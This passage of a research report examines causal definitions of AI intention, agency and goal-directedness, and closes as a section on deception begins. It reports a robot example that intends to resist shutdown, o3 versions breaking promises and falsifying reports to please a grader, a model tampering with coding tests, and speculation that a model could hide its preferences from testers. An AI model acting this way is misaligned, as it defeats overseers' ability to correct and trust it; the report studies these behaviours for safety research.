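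By the 2018 definitions, the algorithm intends to affect viewing time, because comedy would also be worth 2.4 if viewing times were guaranteed to be the same as with addictive content. But the only viewing time it intends to bring about is the one with the highest utility, eight hours. That happens only when the user is asleep, and it is the one outcome the algorithm can't influence. The algorithm doesn't intend to keep drama fans watching, although they are the only reason addictive content does better than comedy.

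According to *Hyperintensional Intention*, a person can intend something only if they believe they have control over it. The paper describes a dental patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but not a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows that one comes with the other. The paper's logic builds in a restriction on what an agent can intend, whereas Ward and colleagues try to get a similar result from their counterfactual test.

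### Building the definition

In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The guarantee now concerns a particular outcome, not whatever value a variable happens to take. Ward and colleagues apply this definition to a robotic surgeon whose patient has a low chance of surviving an operation and no chance without it. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery more attractive. If the patient lives, the robot intended that outcome, because it would have had no reason to operate on someone who was going to survive anyway.

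As in the 2018 definition, a larger set of outcomes is needed when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she wouldn't donate for any one of these benefits alone. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Ward and colleagues conclude that she intends all three benefits but not the newsletter. Under their definition, she intends each benefit separately but not the three as a set. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and donating costs 5, for a net value of 7. If one benefit is guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 4 and she still donates. If any two are guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 8 and she doesn't donate. Each benefit therefore belongs to a minimal pair, but the set of three isn't minimal because two are enough to change her decision.

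The definition must still specify when the agent intends an outcome. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. When the mines are to the east, the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east. But sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever the spy sent. The definition therefore has to guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it unchanged in others.

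Ward and colleagues call this a *contextual intervention*. For a variable Y and a set of settings w, it replaces the equation for Y with a rule in two parts:

- in settings that belong to w, Y takes the guaranteed value;
- in all other settings, Y follows its usual equation.

An ordinary intervention is the special case in which w contains every setting. A contextual intervention can make a variable depend on outside factors that don't normally affect it directly. For example, viewing time may then depend directly on the factor that determines the user's taste.

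The full definition, which they call *subjective intention*, compares policies rather than single actions. Let V(π) be the expected utility of the agent's policy π. Let V(π̂, **Y** ← π | **W**) be the expected utility of an alternative policy π̂ when each variable in the set **Y** takes the value that π would have given it, but only in the settings that **W** lists for that variable. The agent **intentionally causes** the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in setting e if there is a set **Y** containing **O**, a list of settings for each variable in **Y**, and a policy π̂ in the reference set such that:

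1. e is on the list for every variable in **O**;
2. V(π) ≤ V(π̂, **Y** ← π | **W**);
3. no smaller set of variables, and no shorter list of settings for any of them, satisfies condition 2.

The probabilities, equations and utilities are all the agent's own. A companion definition, behavioural intention, does not use utilities and depends only on whether the policy changes.

The table applies the definition to the recommender, whose addictive policy is worth 2.4. The alternative is to show everyone comedy.

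| Users whose viewing time is guaranteed | Value of showing everyone comedy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Comedy fans | 2.0 |
| Sleepers | 2.0 |
| Drama fans | 2.4 |
| All users | 2.4 |

The algorithm intentionally causes drama fans to watch, because guaranteeing that they watch is enough and guaranteeing anything less is not. It doesn't intentionally cause sleepers to watch, because guaranteeing something that would happen anyway adds nothing. Comedy fans are excluded for the same reason, but they are included if we compare the policy with showing everyone drama. If the reference set contains both alternatives, the algorithm intends to keep everyone who is awake watching.

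The result is different if the reference set contains the policy of matching each user's taste. That policy is also worth 2.4, so condition 2 holds without guaranteeing any outcome, and the algorithm intends no outcome. This is accurate as far as it goes, though it may seem to excuse a manipulative system, because the algorithm had no reason to prefer manipulating users to pleasing them. If users who are awake watched addictive content for 1.2 hours instead of one, the algorithm would have such a reason, and it would intend the longer viewing.

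The new definition also drops the requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible one. Suppose the burglar who hopes for diamonds but finds silver had a 10% chance of finding diamonds worth 100 and a 90% chance of finding silver worth 20, with 5 subtracted for effort and risk. Burgling is then worth 10 + 18 − 5 = 23. If he stayed at home but still got the diamonds whenever burgling would have yielded them, staying at home would be worth 10. The same guarantee for the silver alone would make it worth 18, and guaranteeing both would make it worth 28. Staying at home matches the value of burgling only when both are guaranteed, so he intends to take whichever he finds.

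### What an agent can intend

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Their proof checks the three conditions for actual causation:

1. The decision and the outcome both occur in the setting in question.
2. The outcome would have been different if the agent had made the decision that π̂ prescribes. Otherwise, guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would change nothing, and we could strike the setting from the list, which contradicts minimality.
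3. A single decision has no superfluous parts.

They draw the corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. The sleeping user is an example. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise says it follows from this way of defining intent that agents cannot intentionally cause what they cannot influence. The theorem is right, but the corollary is too strong, as the case of the second gunman below shows.

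Two further results concern the model's graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that directly depend on it. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under π and π̂, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to utility, guaranteeing the outcome does not affect the agent's utility. In both cases, minimality excludes the outcome. The graph alone therefore shows that Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, since no path leads from the car to his utility.

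Conversely, every graph with such a path allows intent. To show this, Ward and colleagues choose equations that make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that utility is high when the decision is "high" and low when it is "low". An agent that chooses "high" then intends every step on the path, because if any one of them were guaranteed, "low" would be just as good. This shows only that some equations produce intent. The malicious Bob who values the loss of the car at 5, for instance, doesn't intend to destroy it, although a path leads from his decision through the car to his utility.

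### Instrumental control incentives

The same path test had already appeared in work on a related concept. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive* by asking whether it would matter to the agent if its decision affected one variable differently while affecting everything else as before. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes, if under every optimal policy there is some d for which

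E[U when X is set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

Bob gets 70 from lighting the fire. If we leave the fire burning but set the payout to what it would have been without a fire, he loses the garage for nothing and gets −30, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the payout. Setting the car to its no-fire state changes his utility only if he is malicious, in which case it falls from 75 to 70. The malicious Bob therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the car, even though he doesn't intend to destroy it. Such an incentive exists whenever the decision affects utility through the variable, while intent also requires that this effect help determine the choice. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues describe the 2015 account of intention as more refined than their concept.

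*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forerunner of this concept to fix much the same mistake as in the sleeping user example. Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive on any variable it would benefit from controlling, so a chess program always had an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program had no way to cause it.

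The path test is useful to designers because it requires no numbers. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the recommender, posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the path from the user's changed opinions to the system's utility, so the system has no incentive to change those opinions and can't intend to. It works only if the model predicts what the user would click on if earlier posts hadn't changed their opinions. Posts can still change opinions as a side effect.

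Instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, are a long-standing worry in AI safety. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. To do so, it has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. Suppose coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each task subtracts 1, so fetching the coffee is worth 7. If the robot were certain to stay on anyway, getting the coffee without resisting would be worth 8. The robot therefore intends to stay on, even though its utility depends only on coffee and effort. By the same reasoning, it intends to get the beans and operate the machine. In a setting where nobody tries to switch it off, it stays on but does not intentionally cause this.

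### When a means is also an end

Ward and colleagues do not test their definition on the student who values both good grades and the job they lead to. The analysis of that example, and of the gunman example below, is this report's own.

The exam case has only one setting, so contextual interventions make no difference. Guaranteeing the grades alone would still stop her studying, so minimality again excludes the job.

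The best reply is to separate the two things she values in the model. A structural causal influence model can have several utility variables, and the definition allows the guaranteed set to include them. One utility variable can record the 10 she gets from grades and another the 10 she gets from the job. Guaranteeing her only the 10 from grades, without the grades themselves, makes not studying worth 10, and so does guaranteeing only the job. Neither is enough to match the 19 she gets from studying. Guaranteeing both makes not studying worth 20, so the pair is minimal and she intends to get the job. This has the same effect as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's extra variable for a sense of accomplishment, without assuming she has that feeling. However, the modeller must know how the agent's utility divides up, which is hard to determine for a system trained on a single total score.

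Changing the test instead, so that guaranteeing the grades does not also bring about the job, would fix the exam case but give the wrong result for the coffee robot. The test counts means as intended only because their consequences follow from the guarantee. If guaranteeing that the robot stays on did not also lead to the coffee, the guarantee would be worth nothing to the robot, and under the new test the robot would not intend to resist shutdown.

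Minimality now applies to settings as well, which creates a new version of the problem. If the burglary costs 12 instead of 5, it is worth 16. Guaranteeing the silver makes staying at home worth 18, more than the burglary, while guaranteeing the diamonds makes it worth only 10. The burglar therefore intends to take silver if he finds it, but does not intentionally take the diamonds he was hoping for if he finds those instead. Separating his utilities doesn't help, because he values only one thing in each setting. It would be more natural to count any setting in which the guarantee makes the alternative more attractive, whether or not the others would have been enough, though applying the same rule to variables would make the malicious Bob intend to destroy the car.

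### When a backup would have done it anyway

A gunman wants someone dead and values that outcome at 100. A client will also pay him a fee worth 10 to fire, and he counts the risk of firing as a loss of 1. He is certain that if he doesn't fire, a second gunman will, and that the victim will die either way. Firing is worth 109 to him and not firing is worth 100, so he shoots the victim dead.

If the death is guaranteed, holding his fire is still worth 100, so he still fires. If the fee is guaranteed, holding his fire is worth 110, so he doesn't fire. By the definition, he intends to collect the fee but not to kill. Yet his shot is an actual cause of the death, just as Suzy's throw breaks the bottle while Billy stands ready to throw. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calls such cases preemption. The actual-cause test assumes the second gunman doesn't fire, while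 the intent test allows the second gunman to fire.

The best reply is that the definition correctly explains why he fired. He expected the death whatever he did, so it gave him no reason to take the risk, and without the fee he would have left the job to the other man. Under the definition, he does intend to hit the victim if we add a variable for his bullet hitting the victim and make the fee depend on it, because guaranteeing the hit then brings him both the fee and the death.

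I find this reply convincing only while the gunman is certain.

Suppose the second gunman has a 10% chance of missing. Firing is still worth 109 to the first gunman, and holding his fire is worth 90. Guaranteeing the fee would raise the value of holding his fire to 100, and so would guaranteeing the death in the settings where the second gunman would miss. Only both guarantees together make holding his fire at least as good as firing. Under the definition, then, the first gunman intentionally causes the death if the second would have missed, but not if the second would have hit, even though he reasons identically in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Treating each setting separately gave the right answer about the sleeping user, but there the algorithm's choice of video did not cause the viewing, whereas here the first gunman's bullet killed the victim.

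Other tests of intent do not depend on the backup in this way. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a legal definition from Duff, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The gunman clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether he meets the third is debatable, but the answer doesn't depend on the backup's aim.

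The corollary fails if the gunman has a different motive. Suppose there is no fee, but the second gunman is his brother, and sparing him from having to kill is worth 10. Firing is again worth 109 and holding his fire 100. If the death is guaranteed, holding his fire is still worth 100. If the brother is guaranteed not to fire, it is worth only 10, because the victim lives. If both are guaranteed, it is worth 110, more than firing, so the pair is minimal and the gunman intends the death, even though the victim would have died under every policy. The published proof doesn't account for this case because it changes the decision while holding nothing else fixed. The theorem about actual causes still holds if we also fix the brother's action at not firing, as the actual-cause test permits. But the definition implies that the gunman intends to kill if he shoots to spare his brother but not if he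 shoots for money.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a man named Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that if Jones were certain of Black's plan, he would not be blameworthy for the death, although he would intend to kill Smith. Their definition supports the claim about intent only if Jones has a motive like the brother's, such as wanting to avoid Black's persuasion.

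Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that an agent can be responsible for an outcome even if it was certain that a backup would otherwise have caused it. If each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, none of them believes he is making the death more likely, so nobody is responsible under a rule that considers only that probability. Beckers calls this unacceptable and adds a second condition, under which an agent who caused an outcome is also responsible if it could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome without making the outcome more likely. The gunman who shoots for the fee meets this condition, since he could have held his fire without making the victim more likely to die. He is therefore responsible for the death on Beckers's account, whether or not he intended it.

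## Inferring intent from how behaviour changes

To compute subjective intention, we need the agent's own beliefs and utilities. The example specified Bob's, but we can't simply look up those of a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that requires neither. An observer guarantees an outcome, lets the system choose again, and checks whether its choice changes.

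### Systems that would adapt

This approach relies on the definition of agency that Sahbane and colleagues adopted from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, a system is an agent only if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

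Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The mouse first has to learn about the change, so the experimenters make the change in every trial and wait for its behaviour to settle.

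A further experiment separates ends from means by changing the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

Whether a system adapts can depend on what we include in it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and off as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but a policy generally won't adapt once its weights are frozen.

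Retraining a trained network with an outcome guaranteed tests the training process as well as the network. Changing only the network's inputs takes much less compute, but it shows only how the network has already learned to respond.

### Behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues represent an adaptive system as a *policy oracle*, Γ, a function that takes an intervention and returns the policy the system would adopt under it. Γ(M) is the policy the system adopts in the unaltered model M, which for Bob is to light the fire. The oracle returns "leave the garage alone" if the payout is guaranteed, and "light the fire" if the car is certain to burn anyway.

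Now let π = Γ(M), and let M(**Y** ← π | **W**) be the model in which the outcomes of π are guaranteed for the variables in **Y**, in the settings that **W** lists. The definition of **behavioural intention** follows that of subjective intention, but replaces the comparison of expected utilities with a change of policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M(**Y** ← π | **W**)).

As before, the setting in question must be on the list for every intended outcome, and no smaller set of variables or shorter list of settings may be enough to change the policy. But M now describes the actual environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it.

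Almost anything that adapts can satisfy this definition. Ward and colleagues accept this, but say the definition is more appropriate the better we can model the system as maximising a utility function.

### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent behaviourally intends to cause an outcome if and only if it subjectively intends to, given two assumptions:

- **Robust optimality.** Under every intervention, the agent adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility.
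- **No departure without gain.** The agent adopts π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π gives it strictly more utility.

In the proof, guaranteeing the outcomes of π does not change how good π is, so any change of policy must be due to a change in the value of the alternatives. Suppose the guarantee makes the agent switch to π̂, but the agent had no subjective intention. Then π was still strictly better than π̂ with the guarantee, so the agent switched to a worse policy, which contradicts robust optimality. Conversely, suppose the agent did have the subjective intention, so that π̂ is at least as good as π once the outcomes are guaranteed. If π̂ is better, robust optimality requires the agent to switch. If the two are equally good, the agent switches because it no longer gains anything by departing from π̂.

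Ties between policies are common in these examples, so the assumption about how an agent breaks them matters. If drama fans are guaranteed to watch, the content recommender does equally well by showing everyone comedy or showing everyone addictive content. The recommender subjectively intends to keep drama fans watching, but an observer will detect this only if the recommender switches to comedy once they are guaranteed to watch. The no-departure assumption ensures this switch by treating comedy as a default. Kenton and colleagues make a milder assumption, that an agent ranks equally good policies in a fixed order and always picks the first. A recommender that ranked addictive content first would keep showing it, and the observer would miss the intention.

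Robust optimality is much more demanding, because it requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about everything relevant to its choice. If Bob has forgotten that his insurance lapsed, he burns down a garage worth 30 to him and gets nothing, so he isn't robustly optimal. Burning the garage actually produces no payout, so the observer has to guarantee that outcome, and the obvious way is to tell Bob that the insurer won't pay, whatever he does. Bob then leaves the garage alone. Because his policy has changed, the definition, applied mechanically, implies that he intended not to be paid.

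Besides these two assumptions, the theorem requires the reference set to include every policy available to the agent. Otherwise the two definitions can disagree, because subjective intention compares the agent's policy only with those in the reference set, whereas behavioural intention lets the agent switch to any available policy. For example, the man who chose between two jobs switches from job 1 to job 2 if we guarantee that his girlfriend will be impressed, but stays in job 1 if we guarantee only the money. He therefore behaviourally intends to impress her but not to earn the money, whereas he subjectively intends both when the reference set contains only having no job. To find what he intends relative to having no job, an observer could withdraw the offer of job 2 and repeat the test.

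### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied their definition to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The player starts at the left of each level, and the coin is normally at the far right. Lauro Langosco and others had found that an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end rather than to get the coin. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did not intend to get the coin, but that an agent trained on levels with coins in many different places did, because it changed course to collect them.

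They acknowledge that the definition strictly requires checking combinations of outcomes, which was not feasible. For the first agent, the experiment shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason to run to the end. Placing a coin in an agent's path also does not guarantee that the agent will collect it. Even so, the contrast between the two agents is hard to explain unless the coin mattered to only one of them.

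Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence guaranteeing some outcome, and counted its policy as changed if the meaning of its reply changed. In one case, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek medical help.

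In another case, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. The apple is a useful control, which the ambulance case lacks, because it shows that mentioning just any fruit was not enough to stop the hints.

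They also tested a means to this end by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like until the user said "monkey", and then tried to get the user to say "banana". This test is slightly different because GPT-4 got the user to say "monkey" before it stopped pursuing that outcome, rather than being guaranteed it in advance.

These were demonstrations, and the published table gives only one exchange for each condition. A language model can respond differently to small changes in wording, so an experiment would need many rewordings of each prompt. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is roughly a robustly optimal policy oracle because it adapts to a wide range of tasks. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that any system that adapts nearly optimally must have learned an approximate causal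 model of its environment. But GPT-4 can do well at many tasks without responding optimally to the guarantee in a given test, and the next case suggests that its response is sometimes suboptimal.

### When the guarantee changes something else

In the last demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the definition implies that it had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

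Ward and colleagues give two readings of this result. On the first, the definition is wrong because the observer has misidentified GPT-4's causal model. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4, just as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. It would then have learned what the text was from the added sentence, so teaching the user through the original translation would have been unintentional. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional.

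The first reading matches the case of Bob's lapsed insurance, where announcing the guarantee also corrected a mistake. The second defends the definition less well. If the sentence changed GPT-4's goals, we can't infer from the refusal why it translated the text before they changed. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This problem arises with language models in general, because the prompt both describes the situation and helps to set the goal.

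A better experiment could test the two parts of the sentence separately. The user could mention C-4 but say that they don't know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, mentioning C-4 would be enough to explain the refusal. The user could also say that they already know what the text says, without naming its subject. If GPT-4 still translated the text, there would be little evidence left that it intended to inform the user.

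### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more recent experiment addresses this problem. During training, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores from the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues more generally that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well to further those goals.

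In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that presented certain claims as fact. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

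Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task, but could complete the task only by using it. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
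|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In a second test, where models could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one. The differences are more informative than the individual percentages because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

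The researchers found a similar trend in choices of no moral importance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They trained models on every pairing of four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models sided with the grader more strongly later in training, whichever authority opposed it. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

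A further check used models already known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. On one style choice, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. The same comparison for a second model, Kimi K2.5, showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

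Two features of the design address the problem that the C-4 case exposed. Højmark and colleagues first tried teaching models about one authority at a time, but the models drew further conclusions. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, and inferred that the leadership must want it too. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks that inference. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models could recognise this as a test. One model decided to side with users, reasoning that graders would reward it.

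The experiment has the same general form as Ward and colleagues' test, but it changes which action earns the grader's approval rather than guaranteeing an outcome. This is closer to moving the mouse's cheese. A test of behavioural intention would teach the model that the grader gives full marks whatever the model does, then check whether the model still breaks its promise. The existing results are still good evidence that approval was among the late version's reasons for acting. They don't show whether it wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both.

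The researchers tested copies that they had trained further on documents, so their conclusions about the original model assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They checked the method on three models they had each trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. A model that shows no difference might not aim to please the grader, or might have failed to recall the documents. The trend over training comes from a single run.

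### Other ways to infer goals

Some researchers measure how effectively a system brings about an outcome, instead of guaranteeing the outcome and looking for a change. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) does this for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the agent's policy reaches some set of states with probability p, while the best and worst available policies for reaching them do so with probabilities p_max and p_min. The *intention quotient* is

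(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min).

The difference p_max − p_min is the *scope of agency*, and it measures how much the agent's choices matter. Suppose a self-driving car could make the probability of hitting a pedestrian anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its policy makes it 0.3. The quotient is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. On an icy road where the car can only vary the probability between 0.48 and 0.52, a policy that makes it 0.51 has a quotient of 0.75, but the scope of agency is only 0.04, so the quotient is weak evidence of intent. Investigators set an upper threshold for evidence of intentional behaviour and a lower one for evidence of non-intentional behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses these measures to analyse harm after it has happened, and adds counterfactual scenarios to the evidence.

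The quotient does not distinguish intended effects from side effects. Lighting the fire is the best way for Bob to collect the payout and also the best way to destroy Alice's car, so his quotient is 1 for both.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence, from random to optimal, and assume that each is otherwise as random as possible. They find the level that best predicts the system's behaviour, then score the system by how much better that level predicts its behaviour than the assumption that it acts at random.

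Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns that same 80% chance to going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, since the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, which is always zero for goals that the system can't affect.

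This measure also fails to separate Bob's payout from Alice's car if we watch him only once, but it can separate them without a guarantee if his circumstances vary naturally. Suppose he owns many garages, each with someone's car beside it. Half of them are insured, he knows which, and he burns only those. A utility function that depends only on the cars can't explain why he spares the uninsured garages, so it predicts no better than chance and scores 0. One that depends only on the payouts predicts that he burns the insured garages but not that he spares the others, and scores 0.35. One that depends on both payouts and garages predicts everything he does and scores 0.69.

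A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by estimating a model's capabilities from subtasks, then measuring how fully the model uses them in a larger task that requires several together. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed by this measure. The method helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't try, but it doesn't reveal goals that nobody assigned, because the researchers supply the goal.

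Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, treat the agent as acting on a causal system from outside. Their models link two copies of the system. One represents what would have happened without the agent, and the other represents what happened after the agent intervened. The agent chooses its intervention by considering the outcome in the first copy.

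They use this to detect agents from data alone. In a house where the weather and the heater both affect the temperature but not each other, the two should be statistically independent. If someone turns on the heater whenever the room would otherwise be cold, the heater will tend to be on in cold weather. An investigator who trusts the causal model can take this correlation as a sign of an agent. But a thermostat would produce the same correlation, so the method detects control without establishing agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense. It also misses an agent that sets the heater exactly as the system would have anyway.

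Compagno and Zennaro infer what an agent intends from how its behaviour changes under interventions. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. If smokers change their behaviour when we alter the pleasure but not when we alter the damage, they smoke for pleasure. Unlike the equivalence theorem, this method doesn't require the agent to act optimally, so it could reveal that someone smokes *in order to* damage their lungs. But it assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, so it would exclude Louis and perhaps GPT-4 in the C-4 case. Their basic procedure also tests every combination of possible effects, so it doesn't scale to large models.

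### Whose model is it?

Every method so far starts with an observer choosing some variables. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness therefore can't be measured objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is optimal for reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. But that is a problem only if zero means that the mouse has no such goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures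 the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

The problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. For example, in one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching any of several goal squares in a grid, then searched for the utility function that best predicted that policy. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares fitted better than the one they had used.

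Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as a perfectly rational agent if its utility function is constant, because every action is then optimal. They exclude such cases by requiring an agent's behaviour to differ between at least two situations, but this doesn't determine which of the remaining utility functions is correct.

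The best reply is that these measures make the candidate goals explicit. MacDermott and colleagues require the observer to specify which variables are decisions and which are possible targets. Two observers who agree on these and on how the environment works will get the same score for the same mouse. If they disagree about the candidates, they can often find an experiment to settle the question. For example, if one thinks the mouse wants cheese and the other thinks it wants to stop being hungry, they can feed it something else first and see whether it still goes for the cheese. Guaranteeing outcomes is particularly useful here because it can separate goals that normally go together.

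This answers the objection that the scores are arbitrary, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the system is pursuing. Including every variable, even the system's own actions, doesn't help, because any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score when its own actions are the target.

Even with the right variables, the observer's model may not match the system's, and Ward and colleagues say their test requires that match. Højmark and colleagues face the same problem, since a model's concept of "the grader" may differ from the one in their documents. They think more capable models may represent such roles more clearly, but that heavy reinforcement learning could produce concepts that ordinary text doesn't express well. A capable model might also notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide the preferences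 the test was meant to reveal.

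## Deception defined in causal games

Most people would say that a language model that hid its preferences from the researchers testing it was deceiving them. Deception requires intent, but it also requires the researchers to end up believing something false. A definition therefore needs tests for both intent and belief, and a causal model with at least two agents.

In 2022, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli defined an *incentive* to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions, and in 2023 they defined deception itself.

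### Incentives to deceive

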